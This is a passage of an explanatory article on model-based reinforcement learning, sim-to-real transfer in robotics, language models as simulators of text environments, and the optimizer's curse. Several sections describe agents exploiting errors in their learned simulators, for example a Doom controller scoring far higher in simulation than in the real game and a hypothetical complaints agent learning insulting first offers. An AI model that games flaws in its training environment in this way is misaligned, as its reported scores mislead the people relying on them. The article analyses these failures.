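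The simulated scores were highest at a temperature of 0.10, so nobody could have picked 1.15 from them. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, which requires testing controllers in the real game. One round of recording and training was enough for Take Cover. For harder tasks, they suggest repeatedly recording the trained controller in the real game, retraining the predictor on the new recordings, and training the controller again.

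### Shorter simulations

Randomness makes the whole simulation harder, including the parts that were accurate. Other methods limit how far the agent relies on its model. A simulated game of Doom could run for 2,100 steps, with each step starting from the predictor's last output. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the real game's rules, a 5-step simulation would stay realistic 95 per cent of the time, and a 200-step simulation only 13 per cent.

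In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) therefore start many short simulations from real situations. Their agent acts in the real environment and stores every state it visits. It then picks stored states at random, simulates a few steps from each with its current policy, and uses the simulated steps to improve the policy. Instead of simulating further, it estimates the long-run value of everything after the last step. It retrains the model it simulates with as it collects more real experience. Sutton's Dyna corresponds to the case where each simulation lasts one step.

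They also worked out how much a good simulated result guarantees. For simulations that run the whole length of the task, the guarantee has the form

real value ≥ simulated value − *C*.

If the policy hasn't changed since the agent collected its data, *C* = 2γ*re*/(1 − γ)². Here *r* is the largest reward in one step, γ is the discount on later rewards, and *e* is the model's error per step, measured by how far its probabilities are from the true ones. With *r* = 1, γ = 0.9 and *e* = 0.01, *C* is 1.8, and the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to later rewards, *C* is 198 and the highest possible value is 100, so the guarantee is useless even though the model's error is only 1 per cent per step.

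For short simulations of *k* steps, the penalty with γ = 0.99 is proportional to

100 × *d* × 0.99^*k* + *k* × *e*,

where *d* is how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Longer simulations reduce the part with *d*, because they show more of what the new policy would do, but they also add up more of the model's errors. If *d* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.08, the sum is 10 with no simulation at all, falls to about 9.8 at 23 steps, and is above 10 again from 48 steps on. If *e* is 0.11, any simulation is worse than none.

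A first version of this calculation used a worst-case assumption about how fast the model's error grows as the policy changes, and it implied that the agent should never use the model. Janner and colleagues then measured that growth and found that it was slower for models trained on more data, which justified simulations of at least one step. They report that their method learned faster than earlier methods that used a learned model and eventually matched the best methods that didn't. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on their method by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the simulations accordingly.

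### Avoiding what the models disagree about

Janner and colleagues also trained several models, each on a different random sample of the data, and picked one at random for every simulated step. Such models tend to agree where data is plentiful but make different predictions where it is scarce. A movement that extinguishes fireballs in one model will probably fail in the others, so a policy that depends on it scores badly.

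Some agents can't collect new data and have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. *MOReL* (2020), a method by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, steers such an agent away from actions whose results its models predict differently. For each situation and action, it finds the largest distance between any two models' predictions, and it treats the action as unknown if that distance exceeds a threshold. If three models predict a robot's next position as 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 metres and the threshold is 0.3, the action is unknown, because the largest distance is 0.6. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a simulation that reaches an unknown action then moves to a state called HALT, which it can't leave and which carries a large negative reward. The agent therefore learns to stay with situations and actions on which the models agree.

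A related method, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from a plan's predicted value, and the penalty grows as the models disagree more. If one plan has a predicted value of 100 and a penalty of 30, and another has a predicted value of 85 and a penalty of 2, the agent chooses the second plan, at 83 against 70. This is sensible if the 100 comes from an error, but if the first plan really is better, the agent misses out on it.

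These methods discourage unfamiliar moves, whereas Dyna-Q+ gives a bonus for moves the agent has neglected. That bonus is useful only if the agent can try those moves in the real environment. An agent with only recordings would collect the bonus in simulation and never find out what the moves really do. But an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can't find a shortcut that its recordings don't cover.

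Models can also agree and all be wrong, since they learn from the same data and usually have the same form. Several Doom predictors running at a temperature of 0.1 would presumably all predict that monsters never fire. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) measured how well disagreement tracks error in a task where a simulated dog has to run, using several estimates of long-run value instead of several predictors. The rank correlation between the estimates' disagreement and their error was between 0.46 and 0.68, depending on how the agent chose its actions. So disagreement is a useful warning, but it misses some errors and gives false alarms.

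### Planning again after every step

An agent can also replan after each action. It plans a few steps ahead, takes the first, observes the result, and plans again from there. The Freshman Apprentice's forecasts were almost right one week ahead, so they would stay close to the truth if he restarted them from each week's measurement. But replanning doesn't help a warden who has to pay for restocking ten weeks in advance.

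The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, are among the best-known successors to the Doom experiment. DreamerV3 appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and Dreamer 4 was released that September. Both train a policy inside a learned simulator. In the original Dreamer, as Spieler and Behnke set it up, each simulation starts from a recorded situation and runs for 15 steps, and the program estimates the value of what comes after. Such programs normally plan only during training and then just apply the policy.

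Dream-MPC adds replanning. At each step, the standard version takes five short action sequences from the policy, adjusts each to raise its predicted value, and carries out the first action of the best one. It looks three steps ahead and runs the model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for a common method that tries hundreds of sequences. It also subtracts a small penalty for differences among its value estimates.

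Spieler and Behnke tested this on 24 control tasks, in which the "real" environment was itself a hand-built physics simulator. Combined with a program called BMPC, which already replans in another way, Dream-MPC raised the average score by 20.5 per cent. But replanning did not help consistently. On eight robot-arm tasks, BMPC's policy succeeded 83 per cent of the time with no replanning, compared with 79 per cent for Dream-MPC and 58 per cent for BMPC's own planner. These averages come from three training runs per task, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

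The disagreement penalty can also lower an agent's scores. When Spieler and Behnke added it to another program, TD-MPC2, the average score on eight tasks with a humanoid robot fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399.

Spieler and Behnke checked for model exploitation by comparing predicted with actual returns on the Acrobot Swingup task. A policy that exploits its model should do much better in the model than outside it, as the Doom controller did when it scored 2,086 in simulation and 193 in the game. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the differences were small. They conclude that the policy may not be exploiting its model, and suggest that short simulations and replanning are the reason. They made this comparison on only one task, and warn that models of other environments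 may be less accurate. Even when predicted and actual returns match, an agent may have missed a better option, such as the shortcut that Dyna-Q never found.

Spieler and Behnke add that their method needs a good policy to start from, which isn't always available. Looking further ahead reduced performance on some tasks, possibly because the model is less accurate over longer stretches.

### Asking people which simulation looks real

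All of these methods leave the model's errors in place until the agent collects more real data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model by asking people to compare simulated events. Most people can't demonstrate how to fly a helicopter, but they can tell that something is wrong when an object passes through a wall.

People comparing simulated events must be asked which event is more realistic. Suppose a simulated robot reaches its goal in three steps by going through a wall, and in seven by walking around it. Someone asked which attempt was better might choose the shorter one, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

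For a single simulated step, the method treats the model as predicting that a person will prefer event A to event B with probability

*p*(A) ÷ [*p*(A) + *p*(B)],

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each event. If the model gives 0.2 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to stopping at it, it predicts that people will choose the first event two times in three. When they choose the second, training shifts the model's probabilities towards it. RENEW asks mostly about situations where several models disagree, and repeats the process after each round of training.

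In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons with RENEW raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The same number of comparisons about randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2 per cent. In 20-by-20 mazes, the results were 94.9 per cent with RENEW and 93.2 per cent with random situations, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, while random comparisons made it worse.

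Comparisons carry much less information than observations. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed about a million comparisons to match what a model learned from 1,000 observed moves. The environments were small, and a program that knew the true rules gave the answers instead of people. The researchers name both as limitations. Real people would make mistakes that the program didn't.

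The maze test also measured the model's accuracy, not how well an agent trained in the repaired model would do in the real maze. In a maze with 60 open squares and four moves from each, 97.2 per cent accuracy means about seven of the 240 predictions are wrong. If one of those errors lets the agent move through a wall and shortens the route, a planner looking for the shortest path will use it.

RENEW would probably catch only part of what went wrong in Doom. Someone who saw a fireball vanish in mid-air would recognise the error at once. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues used comparisons of single steps, and a monster that doesn't fire during one step looks normal. A person would have to watch for much longer to notice that the monsters never fire. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that some environments may need longer clips, but they kept to single steps because errors build up over long simulations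 and make the comparisons less informative.

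## Robots and software agents that rehearse in simulators

The Doom controller practised in a simulation that another program had learned from recordings. Robots more often practise in simulators that engineers write from the laws of physics, but what they learn there can still fail on a real machine. The *sim-to-real gap* is the drop in performance when a robot or program applies what it learned in a simulator to the real world. Its size depends on which parts of the world the simulator must model accurately.

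### Walking and hammering

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company Figure trained its humanoid robots to walk in simulation. Thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties learned a single policy. The simulated robots crossed varied terrain, tripped, slipped and took shoves. Training rewarded keeping to the right speed, saving power, staying steady and moving like a person. Figure collected years of simulated practice in a few hours, and ten real robots then walked with the same policy, without any adjustment. This is the company's own account, and it includes no count of falls.

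The newsletter Understanding AI contrasts this with an experiment in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated robot hand learned to pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board. When the program earned a reward only for finishing, it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. With extra rewards for partial progress, it needed the equivalent of 50 hours of robot time and learned an unnatural grip. With 25 demonstrations by people in virtual reality, it needed about 6 hours and moved more naturally.

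Rajeswaran and colleagues never tried the policy on a real hand, so they didn't measure whether it would fail there. Kai Williams, in Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* (2026), writes that the awkward grip "probably wouldn't work in real life", partly because the simulator couldn't model friction perfectly. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports a measured gap between simulation and reality for robot manipulation policies trained with a standard method. The success rate fell from 93.2 per cent in simulation to 71.5 per cent in reality when the robot picked up and placed objects, and from 57.8 to 28.4 per cent when it used tools.

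Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, explained the contrast between walking and using a hammer to Williams by saying that "the floor doesn't do anything". A floor pushes back on a foot but stays in place, while a hammer can turn or slide in the hand, and each blow may loosen the grip for the next. Feedback also helps walking robots. Figure's robots correct the forces in their joints about a thousand times a second, which makes up for errors in the simulation of their motors.

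An invented example shows how a friction error can mislead a robot choosing how hard to squeeze a hammer's handle. The swinging hammer pulls on the robot's hand with a force of 30 newtons. A hand that squeezes the handle from both sides with a force *s* can resist a pull of up to 2μ*s*, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The robot gets 100 points for keeping hold of the hammer and loses a point for each newton of squeeze.

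| Squeeze | Simulator, μ = 0.6 | Real handle, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 newtons | holds, 75 points | slips, −25 points |
| 50 newtons | holds, 50 points | holds, 50 points |

The light grip scores higher in the simulator, although it is worse in reality. It is also the weakest grip that works in the simulator. Training that rewards using less force pushes the robot towards such limits, where even a small error in the friction coefficient μ can make it drop the hammer.

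### Training in many simulated worlds

*Domain randomisation* means training a policy in many versions of a simulator that differ in properties such as friction, mass and delay. Designers hope that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with reality. In the hammer example, suppose that training draws μ uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9. The light grip now holds only half the time and scores 25 on average, while the firm grip always holds and scores 50. The robot learns the firm grip, which also works on the real handle.

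An early version of the idea was to add noise to a single simulator. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, built a simulation of a small two-wheeled robot and measured how much its real sensors and motors varied. They used a search modelled on evolution to find controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured amount of noise, or twice that amount. They ran the search five times for each noise level and task, and scored each controller out of ten for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

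| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are the researchers' own judgments, but two of the failures had clear causes. One controller from the noiseless simulation circled the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted and hit things on the side where its controller could not detect obstacles. Another controller, from the simulation with double noise, used two light sensors to steer towards a lamp. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were too dimly lit to drive it forward, but in the simulation random noise regularly pushed their readings high enough. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side. Too much randomness had made the Doom game harder to learn from, and here it also gave the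 search a new error to exploit.

In 1997, Jakobi suggested completely randomising everything in a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising everything that does, according to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017). A controller then can't rely on the invented parts, because they keep changing.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomised only how a scene looked. They trained a program to locate objects on a table using simulated pictures with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions. Many of the pictures were unrealistic. The program's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on real objects, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation, but it was still accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter.

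In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised the physics of the simulator in which a robot arm learned to push a puck to a target on a table.

1. The researchers chose ranges for 95 numbers, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table.
2. At the start of each simulated attempt, the program drew a value for each number and a new target. Most values then stayed fixed, but the delay between actions and the errors in the sensors changed at every step.
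3. The policy controlled the arm without being told the values, and lost a point for each step on which the puck was not at the target.
4. The program adjusted the policy to improve its average score over all the draws.
5. The researchers ran the finished policy on a real arm without further training.

The policy had a memory of its earlier actions and their results, so it could adapt to properties it couldn't observe directly. For example, if a push moved the puck less than usual, the policy could push harder the next time. Peng and colleagues report that the policy did about as well on the real arm as in simulation.

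Developers now do this on a much larger scale. Williams describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 different environments. The resulting policy could put a real apple on a real plate, but the researchers used only rigid and hinged objects, and named cloth, rope, food and close-fitting parts as open problems. Policies trained in simulation can now use some tools, however. *SimToolReal* (2026) treats using a tool as moving it through a series of positions, and reports strong results in 120 real trials with six kinds of tool.

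*DexSim2Real* also reduced the gap by using a large pretrained model to help set the ranges. Its policies succeeded at tool use 77.2 per cent of the time in simulation and 67.8 per cent in reality. The same comparison contains a value inversion, since ordinary randomisation scored slightly higher than an automatic version in simulated tool use (57.8 per cent to 56.2) but lower in reality (28.4 per cent to 38.2). The simulated difference is small enough to be chance, but a developer who trusted it would have picked the worse method.

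### Choosing what to randomise

In *Reticulating Splines* (April 2026), notes on a lecture for his graduate seminar, Benjamin Recht argues that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, or which distribution to sample its parameters from. Engineers may know a plausible range for a surface's friction, but he asks what it means to draw that friction at random.

In the hammer example, if training draws μ from between 0.5 and 0.9, the robot learns a squeeze of 30 newtons and drops the real hammer. Widening the range doesn't always help. If μ runs from 0.1 to 0.9, a squeeze of about 43 newtons has the best average score, by a small margin. That grip slips when μ is below 0.35, but squeezing hard enough to hold the most slippery handles would lower the score more through added effort than it would raise it through extra successful grips. The robot would therefore drop a real hammer with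 μ = 0.32, which the firmer grip learned from the narrower range of 0.3 to 0.9 would have held.

One alternative is to train for the worst case instead of the average. Recht notes that engineers dislike the cautious policies this produces. When μ is 0.1, the robot needs a squeeze of 150 newtons, and the penalty for that exceeds the 100 points for holding the hammer, so the best worst-case policy is to leave the hammer on the table.

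Varying each number separately can also miss errors that occur together. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some robot sensors tend to err in the same direction at the same time, and that simulating this improved transfer to real robots. Recht similarly points out that a system can look stable when engineers test independent errors but be unstable when the errors depend on one another.

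Recht's other main objection is that a model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", which engineers usually can't identify beforehand. Accuracy elsewhere may be wasted. He recounts Spencer Schutz's class presentation of a paper on self-driving cars, in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. Many engineers expect crude models to be good enough when a machine can correct itself quickly and strongly, but Recht says nobody can specify how quickly or strongly it must do so.

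Some important errors don't show up in a robot's data at all. Expensive robots always run with a basic controller switched on, to protect themselves and the people nearby. Suppose that a robot's lean changes according to

next lean = *a* × lean + *b* × correction,

and that the controller always applies a correction of −0.5 times the lean. The engineers see the lean shrink to 0.4 of its size at each step. That fits *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, since 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but it fits *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 2 equally well, and more data from the same controller can't separate the two. Now suppose a new policy applies a correction of −1.3 times the lean. With the first pair of values, the robot sways back to 0.4 of its previous lean each time and settles. With the second pair, each sway is 20 per cent larger than the last, and the robot falls. The economist who fitted a line to years of 2 per cent inflation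 had a similar problem, because all her data came from one policy.

Figure's robots do walk, so these objections don't show that domain randomisation fails. But success on one task is only limited evidence that the method will work on the next, and Figure itself accepts that a policy trained in simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Recht expects developers to repeatedly try the policy on a real robot, add whatever went wrong to the simulator and train again. That can work well if the robot's mistakes do little harm.

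### Language models as simulators

Some agents work entirely through text, by typing commands or using websites. To simulate their environment, a program has to predict the text that comes back after each action. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. They tried large models with and without a few examples, and two small models that they *fine-tuned* (trained further) on recordings from the environments. The table gives the percentage of responses that each model predicted exactly.

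| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| Science laboratory | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| Text adventures | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| Online shop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |

Fine-tuning evidently helped a great deal, since Qwen2.5-7B is the much smaller model. Large models have improved since 2025 and may now need fine-tuning less. The figures for text adventures are somewhat low because correct responses in different words counted as errors.

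Li and colleagues then had seven agents carry out tasks in the fine-tuned simulator, and replayed the same actions in the original environment. "Real" refers to the original environment, which is also a program, so the household plans were not tested in a physical kitchen. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Environment | Acting in the real environment | Acting in the simulator | Simulated actions replayed in the real environment |
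|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| Science laboratory | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| Text adventures | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 |
| Online shop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 |

Plans made in the household simulator worked almost as often as direct action, with a ratio of 0.96. For the shop the ratio was only 0.67, mainly because agents found fewer good plans in the simulator. Simulated and replayed success rates for the shop were close, so plans that succeeded in the simulator and then failed don't explain most of the shortfall. That more dangerous kind of error appeared in text adventures, where one weak agent, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded every time in the simulator, but only 69 per cent of its plans worked when replayed.

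Household tasks were easier to simulate partly because they follow a limited set of rules, such as that opening a drawer always reveals what is in it. Li and colleagues also gave the household simulator a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of closed drawers. The shop simulator had no such description. The shop has 1.18 million products, according to *ReAct* (2022), an earlier study that used both environments. When an agent searches for a red cotton shirt, the simulator has to invent the results, and if the agent plans to buy an invented shirt, it can't carry out that plan in the real shop.

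When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This makes sense if search results are the main thing the simulator can't predict. Given those results, it mostly has to predict what happens when the agent opens a product page, chooses a size and pays. Janner and colleagues also started their short simulations from real situations.

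The simulator could also help with a single decision that an agent can't undo. In the shop, a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate it first and continue shopping if the purchase looked wrong. With up to two checks, all seven agents did better. GPT-4-turbo improved from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent, but with up to 50 checks it reached only 25.6 per cent. Li and colleagues think that repeated checking changes how the agent behaves, so its situation no longer resembles the simulator's training data. Another reason could be that an agent that keeps proposing purchases until one passes is more likely to find one that the simulator wrongly approves.

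### Ranking agents by their simulated scores

A developer might also use a simulator to decide which agent to deploy. In the science laboratory itself, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 66 per cent of the time and GPT-4-turbo 37 per cent. In the Qwen simulator, Claude scored 46 per cent and GPT-4-turbo 50 per cent, so a developer choosing between them would have picked the much weaker agent. When the researchers replayed Claude's simulated actions in the laboratory, 58 per cent of its attempts succeeded, which suggests that the simulator had counted some good plans as failures. A second simulator, based on a different small model, ranked the two agents correctly, so comparing simulators can expose some errors of this kind, much as model ensembles do. GPT-5 came first in both the laboratory and the Qwen simulator, so a developer choosing among all seven agents would still have picked the best one.

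The simulator had learned only from recordings of GPT-4o, so it may have been less reliable for agents that behave differently. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained one simulator on GPT-4o alone and another on four agents, using the same total number of recordings for each. Training on four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered Claude's from 0.87 to 0.75, even though Claude was one of the four.

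Developers hope to train robots in simulators that generate video. Mint (2026) describes Google's Project Genie, which turns a picture or a short description into a scene that a user can move through. A robot shopkeeper could in principle practise in such scenes for far longer than in a real shop. But Project Genie's scenes start to lose coherence within 60 seconds, and the next aisle of a simulated shop doesn't exist until someone enters it. The simulation would also leave out a broken freezer that the camera can't see and the smell of fish rotting in it.

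These limits could affect some policies more than others. Suppose one policy has a robot look at a shelf, turn away to fetch a box and turn back, while another has it keep the shelf in view. If the simulator draws a different shelf when the robot turns back, the first policy fails for a reason that wouldn't arise in a shop. To find out whether the simulator can be used to choose between policies, a developer would have to run several in the simulator and on a real robot, and compare the rankings.

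### Simulating the people in an office

Understanding AI argues that office work also has a sim-to-real gap. A programming agent can practise by running its code, and a mathematical agent by having a computer check its proofs, so their practice is very close to the real task. But lawyers, salespeople and architects deal with clients and colleagues, whom developers can't simulate nearly as well. People may also respond differently once they know they are dealing with an agent, as households did when the government changed its policy. On this argument, AI systems will take over such work more slowly than programming.

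Suppose an agent learns to handle complaints by practising on simulated customers, who always reject the first offer and accept the second. It learns to start with an insulting offer, because the simulation has no penalty for doing so. Real customers might switch to a competitor before they hear the second offer.

The strongest evidence against the argument in Understanding AI's article is progress on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in fields such as mechanical engineering, social work and real estate. The best score rose from 47.6 per cent to more than 85 per cent in about a year. Such rapid improvement across so many professions would be surprising if office skills were generally as hard to train as hammering.

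But GDPval leaves out most of the work that the argument is about. Each task gives the agent the documents it needs and asks it to produce a new one, such as a list of likely errors in a company's purchase orders. The agent doesn't have to find out that a client wants something different from what they asked for, or persuade a colleague to hand over missing figures. The scores are therefore evidence against the claim that office work in general is hard to train for, but they provide little evidence about the parts that depend on other people.

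The argument also applies mainly to agents that learn by practising in simulation, but agents could instead learn from records of how people did the work, or on the job under supervision. Understanding AI predicts that the corresponding methods for robots will be slower and more expensive than simulation, which is a reason to expect delay but not a permanent limit. A more direct test would be to have several agents handle real clients for some months and see whether the ones with the highest GDPval scores also do best.

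## When a wrong model still picks the right action

GPT-5 ranked first in both the science laboratory and its simulator, although the simulator put some of the other agents in the wrong order. Similarly, the driver with Model A took the fastest of three routes, even though the model was off by 15 minutes on each. Four mathematical results help explain when a wrong model still leads to a good choice.

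### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose three options each have a true value of zero, and the agent's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This average grows as the agent compares more options.

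| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for these averages. For *n* options, a formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, comes within 0.01 of every figure in the table:

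average overestimate ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

Suppose a company compares ten projects, each worth $1 million, and its estimates have a standard deviation of $200,000. On average, the project with the highest estimate will seem worth about $1.31 million. With 1,000 projects, it will seem worth about $1.65 million.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that an agent choosing by any set of unbiased estimates does not, on average, underestimate the option it picks. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the option that is really best, while the pick's real value is no higher than the best option's. The agent therefore overestimates its pick by at least as much as it overestimates the best option, and its error about the best option averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

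The effect is largest when the options are equally good, but then it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The next table shows three options with evenly spaced true values and the same errors as before.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

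These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a mistake in the simulation from their 2006 paper. The original paper gave the overestimate for a gap of 1 as only 0.22.

The effect is smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the agent will then pick an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. Model A's errors about the three routes matched in this way.

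When an agent simulates its options in a single model, the estimates often share errors, but a search can still lead the agent to options that the model overrates more than most. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a forum post, gives an example from computer chess. When two strong programs play each other, sometimes both rate their own side as slightly ahead. Each program steers towards positions that it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions that the two programs rate differently.

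### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate part of the way back towards what the agent would have expected before analysing the option:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior expectation,

α = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of the errors ÷ spread of the true values)²].

Kahneman and Tversky's correction for book sales had the same form. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applies the formula to invented charities. The true number of lives they save per million dollars varies around zero with a standard deviation of 100. For well-tested charities, the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For speculative charities, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so α is 0.2 and even an estimate of 600 lives becomes 120.

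If all the charities are equally well tested, shrinking their estimates towards the average lowers the top one but doesn't change the ranking. When titotal simulated 30 well-tested charities, the top estimate typically overstated how much good the charity would do by about 25 per cent, but picking that charity was still the best choice donors could make on the evidence they had.

When some estimates are more reliable than others, the curse can also change which option wins. The table shows what the formulas above imply, on average, for 15 charities of each type.

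| | Well-tested | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 194 lives | 388 lives |
| True value of that charity | 155 lives | 78 lives |

The best-looking speculative charity appears to save twice as many lives as the best-looking well-tested one, but actually saves half as many. In 10,000 simulated comparisons, an agent that trusted the raw estimates chose a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and about 70 per cent of its choices between the two were wrong. When the agent shrank the estimates before choosing, it picked a well-tested charity about 90 per cent of the time and was right in 75 per cent of cases.

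This worked well because titotal knew the spread of the errors and of the true values. An evaluator who thought the speculative estimates were as reliable as the others would shrink all the estimates equally and still pick the wrong charity. One who overlooked shared errors would shrink the estimates too much. Partly because of such difficulties, GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, doesn't explicitly correct for the curse. But it discounts some uncertain evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate depends mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment.

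A company that runs many similar experiments can estimate the spreads from its own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for online experiments at Meta, where teams launch the product changes that test best and then find that the tests overstated the benefit. The method shrinks each result by a different amount, and the paper reports that it removes more of the bias than existing methods. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. A manager who wants an accurate forecast for the chosen product may need a different correction from one who wants to minimize the loss from choosing the wrong product.

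### Being right about the values that matter

An agent can get exactly the right estimates of how good its options are from a model that is wrong about almost everything else. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows when this happens.

Planning programs commonly judge a policy by repeating one calculation. They assign a value to every situation that might come next and work out

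expected reward for this step + γ × average value of the next situation,

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value assignments if this calculation gives the same result in both, for every policy and assignment in the two sets. If the sets include everything that comes up during planning, an agent that plans with the wrong model reaches the same decisions as one that plans with the true one.

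Suppose a taxi driver can wait at a station or a hotel. Half the station passengers take a long trip, which pays $50, and half take a short one, which pays $10. Every trip from the hotel pays $25. In the driver's model, every station passenger takes a medium trip that pays $30. The model is wrong about every one of these passengers, but $30 is the correct average fare, so she still chooses to wait at the station.

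Now suppose that she must return the taxi by six o'clock or pay a $60 penalty, and that only a long trip would make her late. The hotel is still worth $25. The station is now worth 0.5 × (50 − 60) + 0.5 × 10 = $0, but her model still puts it at $30 because it contains no long trips. The new goal produces a value inversion, although neither the passengers nor her model has changed.

A new policy can cause the same problem. If there is no penalty and always another passenger waiting, she could accept only long trips and earn $50 a trip. In her model nobody wants a long trip, so this policy earns nothing. Similarly, the economist's fitted line gave the right unemployment rate only as long as the central bank kept to its old policy.

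Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies or value assignments can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. Suppose a world has 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each. A complete model then has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent probabilities, because for each situation and action the tenth probability follows from the other nine. Requiring a model to give the right results for all four actions and three value assignments can leave up to 280 of those probabilities undetermined. With ten assignments, none of which is a combination of the others, only the true model remains.

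However, a model that gives the right results for two value assignments also gives the right results for any weighted sum of them, even if its designer didn't require that. The driver's model gets the payment for each trip right, so it would also get a 20 per cent tax on her fares right. The $60 penalty depends on a different feature of the trips, which the model gets wrong.

This suggests that a program that can't represent its whole environment should train its model to get values right rather than to predict everything as accurately as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the best predictions may get the relevant values wrong, even when another model of the same size gets them right. They also trained both kinds of model on the same records of random actions in small tasks, including moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained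 on values generally led to better policies in the original tasks, particularly when the models had little capacity.

The designer has to choose the policies and value assignments before knowing which ones the agent will need. As the agent improves, it considers new policies. Grimm and colleagues suggest that a model could keep adapting to the values that come up during learning. They think MuZero, a program that learned to play go, chess and video games, may have done well because its model had to be accurate for many policies and values.

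*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, restates the advantage of ignoring details irrelevant to the task. People in the maze experiments also ignored such details, remembering only the obstacles that affected their route. But if the task changes, an agent can't use the details it left out, so this approach suits a machine with one job better than an agent whose goals change often.

### Why two models almost always disagree somewhere

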